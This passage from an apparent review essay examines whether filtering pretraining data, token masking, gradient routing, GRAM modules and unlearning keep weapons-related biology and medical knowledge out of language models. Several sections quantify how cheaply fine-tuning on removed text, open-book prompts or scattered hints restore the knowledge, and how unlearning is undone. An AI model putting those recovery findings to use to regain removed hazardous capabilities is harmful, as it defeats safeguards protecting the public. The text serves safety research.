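These accuracies come from trivia questions, some of which a model can answer by guessing well, so they probably overstate what a model would recall about an obscure technical subject. Real filters are also more likely to miss a passing mention in a history book than a laboratory manual, which would leave a model with the facts that journalists and historians repeat but few of the details that specialists need. But a filter could consistently miss one kind of technical document, such as badly transcribed papers or pages in a language that the classifier handles poorly. Most mentions of the facts in those documents would then remain in the training data.

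Later steps in preparing the corpus can multiply text that the filter missed. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their best web pages up to seven times, so a missed high-quality page could appear seven times. Rewriting has a stronger effect. Gu and colleagues added short summaries of the key facts to a set of Wikipedia biographies. Models learned four times as many facts when the summaries amounted to 10 per cent of the set's tokens, and about twenty times as many when they amounted to 30 per cent. If a developer has a model condense a filtered corpus into fact lists, this could undo some of the filtering, so it would be better to filter again afterwards.

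A practical skill usually requires many facts at once. Suppose a task depends on ten facts and the model recalls each independently. At the 55 per cent recall rate in the top row of the table, it would know all ten about 0.25 per cent of the time. At 42 per cent, that falls to about 0.02 per cent, or roughly a fifteenth as often. In practice, recall isn't independent, because one document often covers several of the facts, and a user may supply the missing ones. Still, a filter that lowers a quiz score only slightly can reduce a model's ability to complete a long procedure much more, particularly when some steps depend on details that only a few documents describe.

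A model can also know a fact without being able to use it well. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares teaching new facts to existing models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by repeating the same statement and by using varied examples. Models trained on repeated statements often gave approximately right answers, but did worse under strict marking than those trained on varied examples. The gap appeared when questions required them to apply a fact, combine it with others or reason from a changed assumption. The models were fine-tuned, and pretraining may differ. If it works similarly, fifty copies of one article missed during curation would teach a model less than fifty articles by different people.

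A model can also learn to write like a specialist long before it has a specialist's knowledge. *DETER* reports that a model pretrained on text without medicine needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the length of a short book, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still answered fewer biology questions correctly than unfiltered ones after 305 million tokens. The experiments aren't directly comparable because they used different models and subjects, but the results may differ partly because vocabulary and style recur in every paper, while most individual facts don't. A model trained on 50,000 documents that the filter missed might therefore sound much more expert than it is.

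The estimate is least reassuring for skills that draw mainly on text the developer wants to keep. A little French was enough for GPT-2 to begin translating because it already knew English, and the larger of Briakou and colleagues' models could translate a little with almost no foreign text. Similarly, a model that has learned ordinary chemistry or programming needs to learn only what the harmful task adds from the missed documents. If the task adds a few widely repeated facts, 50,000 documents could easily be enough, but they are probably too few if it depends on a long series of specialised details, each found in only a handful of documents.

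## How ignorant are models trained on filtered text?

Two detailed studies compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about weapons-related biology. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, using smaller models and a filter that can pick out single tokens. In both studies, the filtered models lost much of the target knowledge and little else. But the size of the loss depended heavily on the test, and fine-tuning on the missing subject restored some of that knowledge.

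### A corpus without weapons-related biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens, about 410 million documents, came from DCLM, the public web collection. The other 50 billion were mid-training text. Half of this was more web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, instruction-following examples and Wikipedia. The team included a lot of science because a filter can make a visible difference only if the unfiltered model knows some biology. One training run took about five days on 128 processors.

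The team made the blocklist by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out scientific terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject. They kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in papers on general biology. That left 6,178 terms. Some, such as "filoviruses", point fairly directly to dangerous pathogens, but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

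The strictest filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. Other versions sent the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore harmless ones. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two steps removed only 0.94 per cent. If the classifier was roughly right, most of what the strictest filter removed was harmless. The team accepted this because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

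### How much biology the models lost

The team rebuilt the public WMDP biology test because a model can do well on it without knowing any biology, by choosing the longest answer or using other cues in the options. The three models that the team used to find weak questions scored between 50 and 55 per cent when they saw only the four options, without the question. One of them had probably not memorised the answers, because its developer says its training data ends in December 2023 and the test came out in March 2024.

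All three models guessed the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the total. The team removed these to make the harder multiple-choice version, which has 868 questions. For the version in which a model never sees the options together, the team dropped 197 questions that make sense only when the options are shown together, such as those with "both A and C" as an option.

The table shows scores on the two versions, the score on MMLU, and the average score across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading. "Both" means the blocklist followed by the classifier.

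| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both | Both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

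On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the filtered models scored between 9 and 12 points above it. The filters therefore removed between a third and a half of the measurable knowledge. Anthropic's 2025 filtering study found a reduction of a third by the same calculation. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filters removed at least 84 per cent of the measurable knowledge, and the model trained with the strictest filter scored slightly below chance.

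The multiple-choice result probably understates how much knowledge the filtered models lost. Some shortcuts must have survived the removal of 405 questions, and a model with general knowledge of biology can rule out an absurd option without knowing the right one. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' internal activity to push them towards correct answers. This raised the models' scores when the options were visible but not when they judged each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the models had learned a general skill for answering multiple-choice questions.

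The other result may overstate the loss, because that version of the test is hard for any model of this size. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so a filtered model could keep some knowledge that the test would not detect.

Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing practice questions along with the biology. To check, the team fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from which the blocklist had removed the relevant biology. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap of almost 10 points between them remained.

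Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points under every filter, and part of that drop may be because MMLU includes questions on virology and other biology. The general average rose under three of the four filters, mainly because of large gains on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which are probably noise or a side effect of the changed mix of text. The four filters had about the same effect on biology scores. The biology test has 868 questions, so a score of 35 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large for the table to show which filter is best.

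### What happened when the models got the missing text

In the fine-tuning test, the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest such test that O'Brien and colleagues found in earlier published work on comparable models ran for 3,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the biology tests unchanged.

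But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 for someone who already has suitable papers. They go too far in treating this as roughly the price of reversing the filter, because the filtered models never fully caught up in these tests. Still, a determined attacker could afford to repeat the run many times.

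Filtering gave no such protection in the open-book test. But those questions were easy with the abstract at hand, so the result shows only that a filtered model can find a fact in a biology abstract. It is weaker evidence of whether the model could work through a difficult paper as an expert would, supplying the background the paper leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that the model adds little if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, because a person could use the tool directly.

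Combining filtering with circuit breaking covered more of the weaknesses. The combined models resisted open-book questions and did better than models with filtering alone when the prompt included 16 solved example questions. None of the combinations withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

The team also tried to teach the models false biology instead of just leaving them ignorant. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson wouldn't notice, while the other changed the text radically and kept returning to school-level cell biology. They added the rewritten papers to the mid-training mix. When the test was multiple choice, these models learned slightly more slowly during fine-tuning. On the other tests, the false papers didn't help and often raised the models' scores.

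O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the false papers, though full of errors, made the models familiar enough with the field's language to exploit clues in the questions. The errors also varied from paper to paper, because Claude had rewritten each paper separately. The models therefore had no single false account to learn, whereas the correct facts that survived the rewriting would have been consistent across papers.

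### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is wasteful when a subject is spread thinly. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23 per cent of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational pages they used, contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Document filtering therefore removed roughly one non-medical token for every medical one, and it left medical phrases in the pages it kept.

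To filter tokens, they first needed examples with every token labelled. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one theme. With another model's help, they found 600 features in Google's Gemma 2 9B that responded to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that all of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would be labelled. This method was too slow for an entire corpus, so they trained their small classifier to imitate the labels.

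They tried two ways of using the classifier's output. In both, the medical tokens no longer count towards the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 if the classifier marks token $t$ as medical and 1 otherwise. Take the sentence "The nurse gave him amoxicillin and then drove home." With masking, the model isn't trained to predict "amoxicillin", but the word is still in its input when it predicts "and then drove home", so it can learn a little about the drug from the words that follow. Removal also replaces the word with a blank placeholder, so the word never reaches the model. This keeps out more medical information but leaves gaps in ordinary sentences.

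Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well the models predicted medical papers, biology papers and other academic writing. They compared token filtering with document filtering at 521 million parameters, varying the share of tokens removed. When both methods worsened prediction of medical papers by the same amount, token filtering worsened prediction of biology papers less.

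### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The study's best-known result is that token removal slowed the largest model's learning of medicine 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. An example with invented numbers shows how the measure works. Suppose that unfiltered models reach a loss of 3.6 on medical papers with 1 unit of computation, 3.2 with 10 units and 2.8 with 100. A filtered model trained with 100 units reaches 3.2. It took 100 units to get as far in medicine as an unfiltered model gets with 10, so the slowdown is tenfold:

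$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}} = \frac{100}{10} = 10$$

The slowdown can also be expressed as a model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so the computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown then means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with

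$$\frac{1.8 \text{ billion}}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 330 \text{ million}$$

parameters. For a 7,000-fold slowdown, the matching model would have about 22 million. That is smaller than the smallest unfiltered model in the comparison, which had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to rest on extending the trend beyond the measurements. The loss from token removal was clearly much larger than the loss from document filtering, but the exact factor is less certain than it looks.

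The slowdown grew with model size, and a simple calculation shows why it would. Suppose that the medical loss falls with computation $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and as $aC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$. The two losses are equal when the unfiltered model has used $C^{\beta/\alpha}$, which gives

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C^{\beta/\alpha}} = C^{1-\beta/\alpha}$$

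If $\beta$ is two thirds of $\alpha$, every thousandfold increase in computation makes the slowdown ten times larger.

The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine a model learns from text about other things. An attacker would fine-tune the model on medical text, which teaches it far more efficiently, so the slowdown is not an estimate of the computation needed to restore the knowledge.

### Answers to medical questions

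Predicting medical papers is an indirect measure of medical knowledge, and it favours masking, which acts directly on the loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models with questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models trained on filtered text scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

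They also trained the models to chat and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge their answers to common health questions. The token-filtered models' answers were three or four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. They were correct less often, by a factor of ten according to one passage of the paper and up to twenty according to another. Document filtering worsened the answers less. On ordinary requests, all the models did about equally well.

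The mistakes show how ignorant the filtered models were. The model trained with masking blamed botulism on bullying, peer pressure and social media. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all the filtered models began discussing low temperatures. The model trained with removal suggested treating lung cancer by regularly cleaning the lungs. It gave this advice fluently and in numbered steps, so a reader who knew as little as the model might not have noticed anything wrong.

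*DETER* repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, and its results raise some doubt about how selective token filtering is. It measured the models' loss on correct answers, which rises as they give those answers less probability. In the largest model, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. With both filters, loss rose about a third as much on biology as on medicine, and the two filters' ratios were also close in the smaller models. By this measure, token filtering removed more medical knowledge but was no more selective. The researchers chose the share of filtered tokens for a different comparison, so this isn't a direct test of the earlier result.

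The timing of filtering also matters. Rathi and Radford found that, in models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40 per cent of the way through training. A developer who checks only the mid-training text to save money would lose most of the benefit.

### Relearning medicine and learning to refuse

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model at predicting such papers. They compared filtering with RMU, a post-training method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text as one treated with RMU. A model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and one trained with removal needed 13 times as many. With every method, larger models needed less medical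 text relative to their original training, but RMU weakened fastest as models grew.

*DETER* gives the amounts of text for its own models:

| Parameters | Medical tokens needed after document filtering | After token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 |

Token filtering raised the requirement here by a factor of 2.2 at most, compared with almost 9 in the original study. The original study's largest model was nearly twice the size, and the advantage of token filtering seems to grow with model size, though the last row also reflects a higher share of filtered tokens. In absolute terms, 230,000 tokens is about the length of two novels.

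A model trained on text filtered to remove medical content can still learn to recognise and refuse medical questions, but how well it does so depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

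The researchers think that removal makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But it also makes unfamiliar subjects harder to tell apart. Small models trained with token filtering were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one forbidden subject cautiously and refuse another altogether would probably need to leave some text about both in the corpus.

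### How good do the labels have to be?

Medicine is an easy subject to label, because existing models know it well. For an obscure or disputed subject, the labels would be worse. Before Rathi and Radford flipped any labels at random, their classifier already disagreed with the labels from the sparse autoencoder on 11 per cent of tokens. When they flipped a share $r$ of its decisions, the total error rate became

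$$e = 0.11 + 0.78r$$

Randomly flipping one in ten of the classifier's decisions raises its error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. The first few percentage points of extra error did the most harm, and then the harm levelled off. But random flips are a crude imitation of real mistakes, because a real classifier tends to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of text.

Other experiments were more encouraging. In one, the researchers gave every token the label of its whole document or sentence instead of labelling tokens individually. A classifier trained on these rough labels filtered almost as well as one trained on individual token labels. In another, a classifier with 13 million parameters labelled the training data for one with 224 million. The larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller one when both classified tokens, but not when both classified whole documents. This may be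 because each document has many tokens, so errors in individual token labels can cancel out, unlike errors in document labels.

### Does the effect hold for larger and different models?

All of these language models are small by current standards. The largest in Rathi and Radford trained on roughly 36 billion tokens, and those in O'Brien and colleagues on 550 billion, compared with 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 72 per cent on the original WMDP biology test, while the unfiltered biology model, which is only slightly smaller, scored 53 per cent. So nobody has yet shown how much knowledge this kind of filter would remove from a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

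Maiwald and colleagues tested the trend on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some of them on data without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. The gap on viral proteins therefore widened with size, as it had for medicine. They also cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found the same pattern in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

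The loss varied widely between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model, almost all the confirmed loss in predicting mutations was for retroviruses, while scores hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. One likely reason is that the unfiltered models had learned retroviruses best, so those scores had the furthest to fall. Another is that a model can sometimes work out how a viral protein behaves from non-viral proteins, and then removing the viral ones makes little difference.

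Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. Larger models needed more computing, both in total and as a share of their original training, whereas for medicine that share had shrunk as models grew. The databases of viral proteins are public, so an attacker could collect the missing text for almost nothing, unlike the biology papers in O'Brien and colleagues.

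Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility of U-shaped scaling, in which filtering works better as language models grow, then worse once they are good enough to learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Stand-ins for dangerous knowledge

Rathi and Radford chose educational pages because models trained on ordinary web pages knew too little medicine to test, and their classifier marked nearly a fifth of those pages as medical. Text about building weapons is far rarer than medical text, so a filter for it would be less precise and could damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects more than these experiments suggest. But the model would also have fewer examples to learn from when the filter missed some.

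The biology experiments are closer to the real concern, but O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from the same collection of papers that the WMDP developers had used to write questions. They also took the text for fine-tuning and the open-book questions from it. This made the fine-tuning attack unusually strong, since an attacker would seldom have the papers behind the test. But the blocklist was also well matched to the questions, so the filtered models might know more about parts of the subject that the collection doesn't cover, and none of the tests would reveal it.

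## Can unwanted knowledge be confined or suppressed during training instead?

Deleting text has two weaknesses. Filters make mistakes, so the model still learns from the documents they miss. The knowledge they do remove is lost to everyone, including vaccine researchers with good reasons to ask about viruses. A developer could train one model with virology for those researchers and another without it for everyone else, but every further combination of subjects would need another full training run. Some researchers have therefore left the text in the corpus and tried to control where in the network the model stores what it learns from that text. Others have kept the filter and also trained the model against the deleted text.

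### Routing knowledge to one part of the network

In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. How far each weight moves depends on its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed making these adjustments depend on the text. (Alex Cloud later worked on subliminal learning too.) In its simplest form, the update for weight $j$ after passage $x$ is

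$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta \, m_j(x) \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the passage may change the weight and 0 if it may not.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used this form to confine biology in a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. A layer of such a model has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process it at each position. The team reserved 1 of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in every layer for biology. Training then treated three groups of articles differently:

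- Articles labelled as biology passed through the whole network but changed only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the program switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- All remaining articles trained the whole network as usual, since some of them might contain biology that the labels had missed.

After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

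### Why unlabelled text may end up in the same place

Training on an unlabelled biology article can change every weight, so the whole network could learn biology. Cloud and colleagues think the reserved weights still take up much of this knowledge, an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled articles has already made these weights good at predicting biology, and they stay active when the model reads an unlabelled article. The model therefore makes smaller errors on that article, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

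The pretraining loss shows how this could work. Before the model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score. If the correct token ends up with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

If the reserved weights raise $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the size of this gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the pressure to learn the token anywhere in the network is about a tenth as strong.

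Routing can spread beyond the data labelled for it. In one of their 2024 experiments, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of a model's internal signal. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly by measuring how strongly different texts would change each group of weights with all the masks switched off. Text from the target domain mostly changed the reserved weights, as the theory predicts. But it also changed the other weights almost as strongly as ordinary text did. The researchers suggest that the direction of these changes, which they didn't measure, matters as well as their size.

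### Does routing cope with missing labels?

In their main comparison with filtering, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. When all of them were labeled, filtering made the knowledge hardest to recover through retraining.

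They also tried a larger model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so the deletion was hardly selective at first. The team repaired the model with a little training on web pages and then retrained it on two of the biology papers. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology papers, but only 0.03 above it on web pages. This suggests that some of the biology knowledge was confined, though retraining on two papers is a very weak attempt to recover it.

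Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, tried to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

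With filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With confinement, leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The true figures may be higher, because these measurements left out a correction the team used elsewhere. Deleting weights can make a model give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which looks like ignorance but may take only a small adjustment to reverse.

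The Wikipedia experiment had more realistic classification errors, since an article classified as medicine or chemistry can contain a lot of biology. The team compared routing with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general performance, the routed model knew less biology than either filtered model. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 per cent.

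The routed model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the biology in the original training text, to catch up with an unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, and the weakly filtered one needed slightly less, 85 million. The routed model resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse in general. When the researchers stopped training weakly filtered models early to match its general performance, its advantage over them disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

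### Modules that developers can switch off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. Virology text, for example, always changes the virology module but changes the rest of the network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). General text sometimes passes through a randomly chosen module, so that the network works whether or not the modules are on.

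Choosing how often sensitive text may change the shared weights involves a trade-off. In tests on children's stories, never allowing it gave the cleanest separation. Always allowing it made the model better at the topics it was meant to keep, but also much better at the topics it was meant to lose.

The researchers measure knowledge of a subject against an ordinary model trained on all the text:

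$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{steps the ordinary model took to reach the same loss}}{\text{steps in the ordinary model's whole training}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means a model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The table gives average ratios from the experiment on children's stories, in which four topics stood in for sensitive subjects. "Adapters" means a filtered model to which the team added knowledge of each topic with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model by making its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

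| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics absent from their training data, because children's stories share most of their language. The adapters score low on removed topics partly because the model was worse at stories in general.

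The more realistic experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four sensitive subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and the adapters both performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of each removed subject undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, but GRAM and the adapters resisted it roughly as well as filtering did.

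This pattern held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the team trained the two largest sizes only once. As models grew, those without virology fell further behind the ordinary model and recovered less when fine-tuned. But Roland and colleagues caution in a blog post that the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when the team discarded half of the labels and trained 400-million-parameter models. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, GRAM was slightly worse than filtering, at 0.96 versus 0.99. However, the team chose the missing labels at random, so every kind of virology text still had some labelled examples to train the module. A real classifier might miss nearly all the text in one language or on one family of viruses,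 and absorption might then fail. The researchers call such errors an open question.

### Why unlearning after training is easy to undo

Unlearning is attractive because it works on an existing model and takes little compute. But like circuit breaking, it can hide knowledge without erasing it. One unlearning method, RMU, scrambles a finished model's response to a subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU relearned biology from 13 million tokens, a seventh of what the routed model needed.

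### Training against the deleted text

Filtering leaves a model ignorant but still able to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi tried to make learning harder by using some of the deleted text as a negative example. They used medicine as the target domain, as Rathi and Radford had done, and removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on what remained, they took one step on the most medical quarter of the deleted text, this time to increase the loss:

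$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c \, \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\text{medical text})$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. This method, called gradient ascent, balanced resistance and general performance better than six more elaborate alternatives.

The next table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

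| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 times |

Before any fine-tuning, the largest model treated with RMU did worse on medical questions than the suppressed one, so anyone who tested the models only at that stage would have chosen the wrong method. RMU also damaged the model's biology answers about twice as much as suppression did.

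The handling of gradient averages made a similar difference. Training programs keep running averages of past gradients to steady each step. When suppression and ordinary training shared these averages, the model seemed to know far less about medicine, but it recovered nearly all of the additional loss within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Its knowledge of biology also became much worse. The main experiments therefore kept separate averages.

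The twentyfold increase is less impressive in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about the length of eighteen novels and only 0.01 per cent of the largest model's training text. It is also far less than the 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, probably because the unfiltered model in *DETER* was easier to match. That model had trained on educational web pages, so a model fine-tuned on research papers could soon predict such papers equally well. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on more than 100 million tokens of the same kind of article.

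Resistance also looked weaker when the models were tested on medical questions. In a longer attack on the two largest model sizes, the suppressed models kept scoring below those with document filtering, but by the end they scored at least as well as models with token filtering. The advantage in predicting papers is therefore larger than the advantage in medical knowledge.

Suppression also depends more on accurate labels than routing does. The model still learns from medical documents that the classifier misses, and if the classifier wrongly marks a biology document as highly medical, the model is trained against that document instead of learning from it.

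### One public model and one restricted version

A developer can also give trusted users a model that has the knowledge without changing how pretraining works. The developer trains a model on filtered text, then continues training a copy on the text that the filter removed. Everyone can use the first model, but only vetted users, such as biosecurity laboratories, can use the copy. This suits subjects that few people need for legitimate work, because the developer has to vet everyone who uses the copy.

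The GRAM experiments tested this idea with adapters. For each subject, the team trained them on about 80 million tokens, half a per cent of the main training run, split roughly equally between sensitive and general text. Because adapters leave the shared weights unchanged, a company can run one model for everybody and add the extra weights only for approved users. With complete labels, the adapters worked about as well as GRAM and required no special pretraining.

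Adapters may do less well with larger subjects. Roland and colleagues say that adapters benefited from the small amounts of sensitive text in their experiments and may lack the capacity to absorb much more. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that models learn a subject less well when they are trained on it only after pretraining. Adapters also combined poorly. Adding all four together made performance worse on every subject, whereas the model with all four GRAM modules switched on was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. One training run with four GRAM modules therefore offers 16 usable combinations.

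A second version does not correct the filter's mistakes. GRAM may reduce that problem, but it complicates training, and Anthropic has not used it in its production models. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the post-training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. A developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the sensitive modules first, because anyone with a full copy could switch them on.

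## Can a model recover what was left out?

A developer can remove every document about a subject and still have a model that answers questions on it. The model may infer the missing facts, but only those that the remaining text implies. A user or a search tool may also supply facts in the prompt while the model is running, and these can include almost anything that someone has written down.

### Piecing a fact together from hints

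Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn a fact that no training document states. They gave five cities labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each label, giving distances and directions to known cities. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, which is true of every place on a circle around Sydney. A second distance cuts the candidates to two at most, and a third usually settles which is right.

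An ideal reasoner would combine such hints by multiplying probabilities. If $z$ is a possible answer and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are independent hints, then

$$P(z \mid d_1, \dots, d_n) \propto P(z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid z)$$

Hints scattered across training documents can each reveal almost nothing about an omitted fact, yet together they can be enough to identify it. This is a problem for filters because they score one document at a time.

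After training, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57 per cent when the other options came from neighbouring countries, although no training statement mentioned food. The result is a little less impressive because the five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) are among the most famous in the world. The models' distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average, and someone who knew a location only that roughly could often succeed by naming the best-known city nearby. This kind of guessing would not recover a missing laboratory detail, because there is no famous answer to guess.

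The ability was uneven in other tasks. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down its definition if it was as simple as $x + 14$, but they struggled with functions that both multiplied and added. When they had to apply one inferred function to the result of another, they beat the researchers' baseline by only 6 per cent. They did better at pooling weak evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models' answers were inaccurate, but in 22 of 24 cases the probabilities they assigned to possible answers still showed which coin a model had trained on.

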